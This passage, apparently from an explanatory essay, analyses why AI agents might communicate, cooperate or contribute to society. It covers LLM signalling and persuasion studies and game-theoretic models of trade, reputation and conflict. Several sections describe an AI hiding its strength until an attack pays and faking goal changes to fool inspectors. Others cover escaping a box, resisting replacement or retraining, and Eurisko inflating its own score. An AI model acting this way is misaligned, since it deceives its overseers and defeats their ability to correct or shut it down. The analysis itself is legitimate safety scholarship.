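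When the program's payoff favoured higher decisions than the listener's did, the meanings of its messages never settled. In simulations, it sent the same message for all the highest values and reported lower values almost exactly, but it kept inflating its reports and the listener kept adjusting. Both still did better than in the best equilibrium of the original theory. This behaviour may be closer than that equilibrium to how a biased adviser acts in practice, though real listeners rarely adjust so quickly.

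Language models are even more open. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight of them the adviser's role, told them the value of t, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. In the table below, 0 means the messages carried no information about t and 1 means they revealed it fully. The averages omit one model that often ignored the required format.

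| Bias | Most reports an equilibrium allows | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported t + b. A listener who knows the bias b can subtract it and recover t, so the exaggeration gained them nothing. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made hardly any difference. But they could be strategic when prompted. Once Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the equilibrium had, the models built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model.

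The experiment shows that a system able to hide information for its own gain won't necessarily do so by default. We couldn't learn this from the theory of ideal agents. It doesn't make the system honest, though, because a model that adds its bias to every number would mislead any listener who took the number literally.

### How well AI persuades

How much an agent gains from communicating depends partly on how good it is at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasiveness in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted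 with an AI about something non-political. The persuading AIs included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, with the best debaters able to win £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

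| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, check how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have said at any point in them. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed.

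The reason seems to be the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments. This fits earlier large experiments, cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the listener or using a bigger model.

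In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had also agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger, which few voters or donors would do, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The results show how useful persuasion could be to an AI with goals that depended on people, but they aren't evidence that these systems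 have such goals.

The most worrying finding is that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones and left them feeling they had learned just as much. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. An agent that wants donations, votes or electricity therefore has good reason to talk to people and make plenty of factual claims, but their reactions give it very little reason to check whether those claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems.

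## Contributing to society: when helping others serves an agent's own goals

An agent that depends on people can persuade them to help it, but it can also offer them something in return. Contributing to society means any behaviour that leaves other people better off, such as doing a job well, paying debts or funding a clinic. It nearly always takes time or other resources the agent could have used for something else, so an agent with arbitrary final goals needs a reason to do it. The usual reason is that people will return the favour, or will stop cooperating if the agent doesn't help them.

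### When cooperation pays

Suppose an AI runs a foundry and hires the same haulage firm every week. The AI can pay the full bill or invent an excuse to pay less, and the firm can handle the castings carefully or carelessly. The table gives the AI's payoffs, labelled with the standard letters from game theory. The firm's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| Letter | What happens that week | The AI's payoff |
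|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | The AI cheats and the firm doesn't | 5 |
| R (reward) | Neither cheats | 3 |
| P (punishment) | Both cheat | 1 |
| S (sucker's payoff) | The firm cheats and the AI doesn't | 0 |

Whatever the firm does in a given week, the AI does better that week by cheating. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the firm cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the firm cheats. The same is true of the firm, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

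Cheating is less attractive if the two expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose the firm is careful until the AI first cheats, and careless ever after. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 next week is worth to the AI today. It is below 1 if the AI is impatient or if the dealings might end. If the AI never cheats, it gets R every week, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats now, it gets T once and P every week from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

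δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values honesty at 30 and cheating at 14, so it pays its bills. An AI with a discount factor of 0.4 values honesty at 5 and cheating at about 5.7, so it cheats.

The formula holds whatever the AI wants the money for, as long as more money helps. But the argument applies only in fairly special situations, where the firm notices cheating and can respond, and neither side knows which week will be their last. If they knew, both would cheat in that week, so neither would have anything to lose by cheating the week before, and the same reasoning would lead them to cheat from the start.

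The formula also shows that cooperation can last, but not that it will begin. If the AI and the firm each expect the other to cheat every week, neither gains by being the only honest one, however patient they are.

### Reputation

The AI may have reason to be honest even if it hires a different firm every week, because firms share information with each other. Suppose every firm treats it well until they learn that it has cheated, and badly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating once gains the AI 2 now but risks future payoffs worth 18. It will be honest if the chance of the firms finding out is at least 1 in 9.

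Reputation can also make gifts worthwhile. If the foundry pays for a clinic, the town may approve its new furnace sooner, and skilled people may prefer to work at the foundry. But the AI gets these benefits only if people hear about the gift, and it would benefit just as much if they wrongly believed it had made one.

A program called Eurisko found a simple version of this trick in the early 1980s. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, quotes an account by Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored them by how much they contributed to its discoveries. One new rule soon had almost the highest score possible. Lenat's team found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The team eventually had to put part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

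An agent that seeks credit will contribute only as far as people can tell who did what. People can more easily credit an agent for repairing a bridge than for giving advice whose effects appear in ten years.

### Comparative advantage

People may have something to offer even to a machine that does everything better than they do. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. For example, if an AI and a technician can both design parts and repair pumps, an AI that repairs pumps may give up time it could have spent designing parts.

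| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | What one repair gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | 6 | 2 designs |
| Technician | 1 | 3 | One-third of a design |

The AI is twelve times as fast as the technician at designing and twice as fast at repairs. Suppose it needs three repairs. Doing them itself would take half an hour, in which it could have produced six designs. If it instead pays the technician three designs to do the repairs, it gains three designs. The repairs take her an hour, in which she could have made only one design, so she gains two.

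Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this reasoning in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to argue that people and advanced AIs may have reason to trade for much longer than many expect. An AI that was better at every valuable task might still leave the less valuable ones to people, because its time would be worth too much to spend on them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) adds that an AI able to design nanomachines would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc.

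This assumes that the AI's time is scarce. Suppose instead that it can run an extra copy of itself, with a robot to do the repairs, on resources worth only 1 design an hour. The three repairs then use resources worth half a design, but the technician won't do them for less than the 1 design she could make in the same hour, so they no longer have any reason to trade.

### Ethics as an attractor

The case for cooperation led Mark Waser (2008) to argue, in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from anywhere nearby, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Waser was answering Omohundro, who had warned that AIs without goals to the contrary would probably "behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources".

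Waser replied that any agent with enough foresight would see that such behaviour works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". An agent that never asks for help and ignores everyone else's interests will make enemies and do worse than one that gets along with others. He offered human beings as proof that intelligent agents can come to get along with others.

People are weaker evidence than Waser suggests, because we may not be moral out of foresight. In his 2014 paper, Waser himself says that we are restrained by our moral sense rather than our rationality, and that we often use reason to argue against that moral sense. Guilt and shame work partly because we can't switch them off. An AI with the same foresight but without these emotions might behave quite differently.

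Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, found the idea plausible but limited it in several ways. Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, defines an ethics as an optional code that leads an agent to benefit others in ways it believes it otherwise wouldn't. In his example, he is five years old and gives his little sister a toy he is enjoying, remarking that it sometimes feels good to do something for someone else that you don't want to do. The foundry AI has no ethics in this sense, because it pays its bills only when paying is better for it. The repeated game therefore supports only the narrower claim that agents will often behave as if they had an ethics, not Goertzel's claim.

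Goertzel also points out that a society may have several attractors. If ethics is one of them, a society that is almost ethical will tend to become fully ethical, but one that starts elsewhere may settle into something worse. Similarly, the foundry and the haulage firm can get stuck cheating each other because each expects the other to cheat.

His main qualification is that the members of the society must have roughly equal abilities. An oppressed class of people can revolt because its members are as capable as their rulers. If one group were far more capable, he thought members of each group would probably treat each other ethically, while the stronger group exploited the weaker. He doubted that this would ever happen among people, who all have much the same kind of brain, but saw no guarantee that it wouldn't happen with AIs.

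Waser answered in the comments that slavery was a counterexample, since it ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because enslaved people revolted. Goertzel replied that slavery didn't test his claim because enslaved people had never been drastically less capable than their owners, despite what racists believed. Waser's history is also doubtful, since revolt ended slavery in Haiti and war ended it in the United States. If oppression usually ends because somebody is strong enough to end it, a much weaker group has even less reason to expect its own oppression to end.

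### When the balance of power changes

Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman raised the same difficulty about AI in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). They consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI kinder: kindness might serve the AI's own goals, it might become a lasting disposition, or the AI might value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is enough, or likely, in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately bring it about.

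Self-interested kindness is hard to rely on because it depends on what other people can do. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) recounts a talk on the paper in which Fox said that this kind of benevolence results from others' capacity to monitor, punish and reward. People may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence. Fox's example was our treatment of animals, especially horses. Horses were worth feeding while they pulled ploughs and carts, but far fewer people kept them once engines did the work for less.

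Cannon objects that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a happier outcome. But the people in that movement care about animals for the animals' own sake, without expecting horses to repay them, and an AI might lack that kind of motive.

The foundry example shows how the change could happen even if the AI's goals and patience stay the same. P is what the AI gets each week once the haulage firm stops cooperating. If the AI buys a few lorries and P rises from 1 to 2.5, the discount factor it needs to stay honest rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Once P reaches 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, because the firm can no longer make the AI worse off than it would be under honest dealing. The threshold also rises, to 0.9, if P stays at 1 but cheating once would bring the AI 21 instead of 5.

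Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, looks at the decision to start a conflict. He argues that an AI would compare the expected utility of cooperating with that of fighting, taking into account both victory and defeat. To illustrate with invented numbers, let cooperation be worth 60 to the AI, victory 100 and defeat 0. If its chance of winning is p, fighting is worth 100p, so conflict pays once p is above 0.6. In general, the AI fights when

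p > (C − D)/(V − D)

where C, V and D are the values of cooperation, victory and defeat.

An AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning is therefore less of a threat than those odds suggest, because it has less reason to fight when it might lose. Shulman concludes that Omohundro's drives are less dangerous in AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it than in AIs that certainly could.

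The same calculation explains why Bostrom warned of "a danger in relying on instrumental values as a guarantor of safe conduct". An AI with a 59 per cent chance of winning cooperates, while one with the same goals and a 61 per cent chance attacks. People can infer from years of helpful behaviour that fighting hasn't yet been worthwhile for the AI, but not what the AI will do when it is.

An AI whose chance of a successful attack has just passed 60 per cent may still prefer to wait if waiting is safe and it expects the chance to reach 95 per cent next year. Meanwhile it has good reason to remain helpful and to hide its growing strength, because people who noticed might switch the AI off.

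### Why being useful may not keep people safe

Comparative advantage shows that trading with the technician is better for the AI than leaving her alone, but not that it is better than getting rid of her. She needs food, water, housing and electricity, and the AI may have its own uses for the land and energy that provide them. Bostrom writes that people might be threats to such an agent but "certainly constitute physical resources".

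Suppose the resources that keep the technician alive for an hour could instead produce 5 designs. Trading with her is worth 3 designs an hour to the AI, so it would gain 2 designs an hour by taking those resources and doing the repairs itself. She still benefits from trade, but that doesn't protect her resources if the AI is strong enough to take them.

Making herself more useful might not help her much either. If the AI could force her to do the repairs without pay, it would gain 6 designs an hour, less whatever it spent guarding her. It would then keep her alive if guarding her took less than 1 design, but it would have no reason to pay her.

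Thompson, an economist, is more optimistic. He imagines a superintelligence that wants paperclips, needs zinc to make them and cares nothing for the people who own the zinc. He then imagines the people growing weaker, and works out whether the AI would still leave them anything.

| What people can do | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|
| Punish theft, at less expense than putting up with it | Buys the zinc |
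| Move to the territory of a rival AI | Takes some of the zinc |
| Neither, but they produce less after losing everything | Taxes them |
| Refuse to produce a surplus unless it pays first | Pays in advance |

In the third case, the AI treats people much as a sensible dictator would. Suppose it can seize everything this year for a gain of 10, but will then get only 2 a year because people have little reason to keep mining. Alternatively, it can take 6 every year and leave them enough to continue. The condition has the same form as the one for the foundry, and the AI does at least as well by taxing if its discount factor is at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

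The last case is the most surprising, because the AI pays people for zinc even though it gets only one chance to take anything and nobody can punish it. It can steal only zinc that has already been mined, and if people mine only what they need for themselves, robbing them is hardly worth the trouble. The AI does better to pay them in advance to mine more, as long as it is patient enough to wait for delivery and has no better use for its effort.

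Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Even so, most of his better outcomes aren't good. He accepts that people might avoid extinction but be enslaved by an AI that acts as a "rational slave-owner", feeding, educating and healing them because healthy workers produce more.

His conclusion also depends on the AI getting less from people's land once it has robbed them. If it can replace the miners with machines and keep getting 8 a year, stealing is worth 10 in the first year and 8 in each later year, compared with 6 a year from taxes. Even a patient AI then does better by stealing. People also can't deter the AI by refusing to work if it would rather have the land empty. His argument is therefore strongest while machines still need people to keep things running, and much weaker after that.

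The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that powerful agents will leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree, because the agent in their model has reason to harvest even regions it doesn't care about.

### Diversity, and agents that are easily satisfied

Waser replied to Fox and Shulman that an AI would have reason to be sociable even if nobody could threaten it. He relied on the social scientist Scott Page's research on how diverse groups can solve problems better than uniform ones. A single huge mind may repeat mistakes that a group of different minds would notice. Waser expected this advantage to "eventually" make cooperation a stronger drive than selfishness, however powerful the AI was.

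He conceded that this might come too late. He thought that so many people disagreeing with him showed that a poorly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. He therefore wanted designers to build in moral emotions that an AI couldn't remove, including one that would stop it from wanting to be without equals. If designers have to add the wish to have equals, that wish doesn't follow from most goals.

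The argument from diversity is also not an argument for humans in particular. An AI that wanted other points of view could build many machines that think in different ways, and might find them more useful than people.

Other replies involve making cooperation more attractive than a gamble on victory. In her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon presented joint work that she described as mostly Shulman's. She imagined a young AI locked in a box. If it tries to escape, it has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 per cent chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a lollipop. Whether it tries to escape depends on how much more it values the universe than the lollipop.

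For many goals, the difference may be smaller than it seems. Salamon described an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, but only up to a limit. If the limit is low, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the AI prefers getting that for certain to a 10 per cent chance of getting everything. She said that most people, when asked, similarly prefer the certainty of a happy ordinary life to a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting an almost unimaginable number of years.

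The next table shows how much this could matter. In it, an AI can accept people's offer of a secure 1 per cent of all resources, or fight and get either everything or nothing.

| How the AI values resources | Chance of winning above which it fights |
|---|---|
| Twice as much is twice as good | 1% |
| Value grows with the square root of the amount | 10% |
| 1 per cent is all it can use | Never |

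The last row assumes that people keep their promise. If the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they will, it fights once its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. Salamon noted that people might break the deal, or that changes in society might leave them unable to keep it. She suggested making smaller promises that people could keep quickly. An AI with a modest goal might also want extra resources for security, like Bostrom's agent that never stops checking its 32 paperclips.

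Salamon thought such bargains could work only with AIs of intermediate power, because a weak AI is no threat and a very strong one is more likely to win a conflict than to see people keep their word. She thought the approach was worth investigating but shouldn't be relied on. Shulman also suggested it for cases where nobody can build a reliably safe AI. Developers could build systems that are easy to satisfy, and people could commit to treating them well enough to make conflict less tempting.

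Patience has opposite effects in these arguments. In Thompson's model it protects people, because stealing brings a quick gain and a lasting loss. But Salamon suggested an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, since escaping takes longer than a second. A war of conquest may be hard at first and very profitable later, and an impatient agent won't start one. Before relying on either effect, people would need to know whether the AI's best opportunity for betrayal would pay off early or late. (Salamon also expected trouble with building an impatient AI, which might tamper with the clock that told it how long it had to wait.)

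### Giving AIs legal rights

How much an AI gains from cooperating depends partly on the law. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue that it gains very little under present law. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer would replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can therefore expect to be switched off or retrained, however well it behaves. This gives it reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by striking first to destroy or permanently disempower the other, although both would be better off at peace.

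An AI that expects its owner to replace it might value cooperation at 5 instead of 60, in the numbers used to illustrate Shulman's comparison. It would then fight whenever its chance of winning was above 5 per cent. Threatening to punish it would hardly help, since it already expects to lose everything.

To address the problem, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and their interests often differ from ours. Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be shut down would solve the problem, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would make AIs better off only by making people worse off. They also see no need to let AIs vote.

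A contract between people and AIs never to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. But they could make billions of smaller deals, such as people supplying computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. If either side breaks a small contract, the other can go to court and then carry on trading. Each deal leaves both sides a little better off, and a war would end all future deals, so both sides have more and more to lose from fighting. The law could also deter AIs that own property from fraud or violence, because they would have something to forfeit.

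The proposal addresses the part of the problem that comes from mutual fear, but it is less clear that it helps once AIs become much stronger than people. Suppose the new rights raise the value of cooperation to an AI from 5 to 60, so that it will fight only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If the wealth it earns raises that chance from 10 to 30 per cent, people are safer than before. If the wealth raises the chance to 70 per cent, the AI will still fight, and it is more likely to win than before. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their rights to gain power, but argue that the rights would still be beneficial in expectation. They also say that the rights are "not a panacea" and should come with legal duties.

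Lawful trade could also harm people. The technician earns 3 designs an hour, and the resources she lives on are worth 5 to the AI. If she rents her home, the AI can offer her landlord 4, which she cannot match. Property rights would protect people who owned land or shares in the new industries, but would do little for those with only their labour to sell. Those people would depend on taxes, charity or a political system that the rest of humanity still controlled.

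### Whose society?

An agent that contributes to society only because others can reward it will favour those who can reward it most. Suppose such an AI can repair the water supply of only one of two towns. One has 10,000 people and a power station the AI needs, and the other has 50,000 people and nothing the AI needs. The AI will repair the first town's supply, even though repairing the second's would help more people. For the same reason, an AI that depends on a dictator for its electricity has reason to be useful to him, including by helping him control everyone else.

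The most useful partners for an advanced AI may eventually be other AIs. Suppose two AIs can together produce 10 units of a resource without people, and 12 with people's help. If people ask for more than 2 of the 12, the AIs do better without them. If the AIs could also use people's land and energy, and so produce 13 units without people, they would do better without them even if people asked for nothing. The AIs could do all this while being honest with each other and keeping every promise between them.

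AIs may also find it easier to trust one another than to trust us. If one AI can verify that another has adopted promise-keeping as a final goal, as in Bostrom's example, it doesn't need a court to enforce the other's promises. People can't offer this proof, so AIs would have to judge our promises by our record. Experiments can test whether present systems cooperate with one another, but evidence that they do wouldn't show that they would include people when excluding them served their goals better.

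In Thompson's model, people benefit from being able to move only while rival AIs compete for their work. He notes that people lose this option if the AIs collude. They could therefore be worse off among AIs that cooperate perfectly than among AIs that often quarrel.

Waser's ideal wouldn't necessarily favour people either. He adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's description of morality as whatever suppresses selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible, and wants it to apply to every intelligent self, whatever it is made of. He criticises Yudkowsky for wanting machines that would save humanity whatever happened to other civilisations, a goal he considers selfish and likely to make enemies for us. An AI that followed Waser's morality would take people's interests into account, but if machines outnumbered us by a million to one, it might do very little for us even while contributing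 a great deal to society.

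## Whether a useful drive can become a goal in its own right

An AI that learns from people, talks to them and works for them only to serve some other goal will stop when doing so no longer serves that goal. An AI pursues a final goal for its own sake, whether or not it serves another goal. To guarantee good behaviour, a useful drive would therefore have to become a final goal before it stopped being useful.

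Suppose an AI runs a town's waterworks, using resources worth 3 to its main project. In return, the townspeople maintain its computers, which is worth 10. Once it has robots to do the maintenance, it gets nothing in return and shuts off the water. An AI that also valued the town's water supply for its own sake, at 5, would keep the pumps running, because 5 is more than 3. But it too would shut them off if it found a use for the resources worth more than 5. A final goal therefore protects people only if it is the right goal and outweighs the agent's competing goals.

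### Wants that evolution and training leave behind

Evolution seems to have turned means into ends many times. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, point out that people want hot meals for their own sake. Natural selection could hypothetically have given humans a single desire for descendants, and they would then have sought hot meals only in order to have more children. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls the mechanisms behind such wants "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter berries will spit them out without knowing anything about poison.

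Humans have at least two of the three drives as goals in their own right. Morgan Waser, in *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, traces empathy, loneliness and gratitude to a drive for community, and links curiosity to a drive for self-improvement. A lonely person phones a friend without first working out what the friendship will bring. Such wants can persist after they stop serving their evolutionary function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, people who use birth control still want sex even though it no longer leads to children.

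Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect, because it makes rewarded actions more likely without recording why they were rewarded. Suppose a program trains on tasks in which asking a colleague a question nearly always helps. One version asks only when the answer could change its plan, and another asks every time. If the question is pointless in 5 per cent of tasks, and asking it then lowers the reward by 0.01, the second version averages only 0.0005 less reward per task. Such a small difference may easily have no effect on training, which could then produce a program that keeps asking after the answers have stopped helping.

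Something like this happened to the agent that came to value keys more than the chests they opened. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, distinguishes tendencies that a system needs for the goal its developers gave it from those that arise through accidents of training and use. A drive that persists after it stops being useful is an accident in this sense, so developers can't predict it from the intended goal alone.

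Training can also have the opposite effect. If it includes many tasks in which helping people brings no reward, the program may learn when to stop helping. Developers who want it to help regardless must anticipate such cases and reward helping in them too.

Even if a drive survives, it may be aimed at the wrong thing. A program that gets a reward whenever users thank it may develop a drive for thanks, which another program could supply in unlimited quantities. Heylighen recounts Yudkowsky's example of an AI that measures happiness by counting smiling faces, and so fills the universe with tiny smileys. Human sociability isn't an entirely reassuring model either. It includes grudges and loyalty to one's own side, and people who feel real affection for dogs have still bred pugs that struggle to breathe.

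Heylighen doubts that language models have drives of their own. He argues that their goals come from users' prompts, and that the models absorb human values along with knowledge from the text people write. He also thinks separating intelligence from values would leave any real agent with too many possibilities to evaluate and no way to tell which matter. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have many values, as people do, but those values might not be kind.

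His point about prompts may also apply less to systems that work alone for long periods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that agents will rely more on internal objectives as they become more autonomous and get less feedback. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect companies to produce AIs that pursue goals doggedly, because companies want AIs that can solve very hard problems, such as curing ageing.

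Curiosity is probably the drive most likely to survive training, because learning helps with nearly every task. But it would do little to protect people, since an AI can satisfy its curiosity by experimenting on them. A desire to communicate or contribute to society is likely to survive mainly where developers reward it. It would protect people only to the extent that the rewards matched those people's real interests.

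### Why an agent would keep the goals it has

A capable agent may be able to change its own goals, but the usual argument is that it will keep its final goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains this with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which considers switching to thumbtacks. It has to judge the switch by its current goal, and keeping that goal would probably lead to more paperclips.

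An AI that contributed to society only to make more paperclips would have the same reason not to let contributing become a final goal. But if the AI already cared about people for their own sake, this reasoning would benefit us, because the AI would try to keep caring about them.

Miller and colleagues think that if an AI learns to tamper with the counter recording its paperclips, its goal was a high number on the counter all along. On their view, the case may look like an exception because we were wrong about the goal.

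*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* raises the different objection that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent that aims to make paperclips and chooses by predicted results can still see, before it switches goals, that switching will mean fewer paperclips.

People do change their final goals, so an AI might too. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI's only final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise.

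### Rewriting one's goals to win trust

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may sometimes serve its present goal best by changing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice can do an AI a favour worth 10 to it, but will do so only if she expects a payment of 4. Once she has done the favour, the AI gains nothing by paying, so she foresees that it won't pay and refuses. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 5, it will pay. Alice then does the favour, and the AI ends up 6 better off by its original goal.

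A useful drive usually becomes a goal in its own right only under three conditions. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. They wouldn't believe a promise to look after their welfare, because the AI would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. The AI therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and later adds the flourishing of humanity, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

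In the story, concern for people lasts after it is no longer needed, as a guarantee requires. But the same reasoning can lead an agent to adopt much nastier goals. Omohundro suggested that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Miller and colleagues add that it might make itself a more credible blackmailer, or make itself unwilling to accept less than $80 when two parties must agree on how to split $100.

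It might also choose not to become honest. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the surrounding fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 if they destroy the castle and 2 if they raid the fields. If it can't lie, it will tell the attackers when the castle is strong, so they will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and its expected loss is 5. If everyone knows it lies, the attackers learn nothing and always raid the fields, so it loses only 2.

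How much an agent changes depends on its rivals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goals to please them. If it faces a few powerful agents, it will probably make some changes. If many equally capable AIs are competing to survive and can't agree to limit the competition, Miller and colleagues expect them to give up nearly all their original goals for whatever makes other agents treat them favourably. Concern for people would then survive only if it helped an AI compete. (They accept that these cases contradict only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment.)

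The change is also much less likely if partners can't inspect the agent, because an agent does better by pretending to change than by really changing. Suppose people will shut an AI down unless they believe it has changed. It will eventually make 1,000 paperclips if it pretends successfully, but only 500 if it really changes, because it will then share its resources with people. It will therefore really change only if it expects pretending to work less than half the time.

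Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show others its code, or let a program inspect it and reveal only its goals. But developers can't yet reliably read a neural network's goals from the numbers that make it up, so they have to judge partly by its behaviour, which it can fake. An AI could also change its goals but hide a program that would restore the old ones later. The changed AI would have reason to search for that program, but its partners would still have to worry that the search might fail.

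Even if an AI's goals really did change, it could later bargain the change away. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks, which form an alliance by agreeing to value both items equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 10 of each item, while giving in would leave 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Both AIs now prefer 30 thumbtacks to 20 mixed items, so they give in, and the one that originally wanted paperclips agrees to hate them. An AI that had given humanity a third of its concern might abandon us in the same way. It could prevent this by refusing any later change that would be worse according to any of its earlier goals.

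This kind of self-modification is most likely to produce a lasting commitment to partners who can inspect the AI and affect its success. The commitment would protect people if the AI made it while it still depended on them and they could check that it was real. Self-modification is less likely to turn the desire to learn into a lasting goal, since people have little reason to trust a partner more for being curious.

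### Building the drive in

Developers could also try to give an AI the right drives directly. Mark Waser thought intelligent agents would be drawn to ethics anyway, but he still wanted designers to add moral emotions that an AI couldn't alter. He believed that consequences are what matter in ethics, but nobody can predict them reliably, so an AI also needs some unbreakable rules. He proposed measuring how good an action is by estimating its effect on other individuals' ability to meet goals that are useful to almost everyone, such as survival, self-improvement, efficient use of resources and community.

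This is a clever use of instrumental convergence, because it lets an AI help people without knowing their final goals. But it would also help people whose final goals were terrible. And not everyone wants what is generally useful. For example, a monk who has given away his possessions may not want new ones.

Waser's precedent for locking part of a system is Eurisko, a program whose developers protected some of its code to stop it from inflating its scores. Eurisko once produced a rule for eliminating every machine-invented rule, but luckily one of the first rules it eliminated was itself.

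Waser reported Yudkowsky's objection that "sealing off the goal system is not a viable solution in the long term". Yudkowsky wanted friendliness to be the AI's single highest goal, so that it would always want what was best for people. Waser replied that this would work only if the goal didn't contradict itself, nothing outside interfered, and it couldn't be replaced accidentally or maliciously.

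Both objections seem right. If guilt only restrains an agent that wants something else, the agent has reason to evade it, perhaps by handing the harmful work to another program that doesn't feel guilt. If it feels guilty only about harm it knows of, it also has reason not to find out, like people who eat meat but avoid films about slaughterhouses. An emotion that the agent would choose to keep is safer, but then locking it in matters less.

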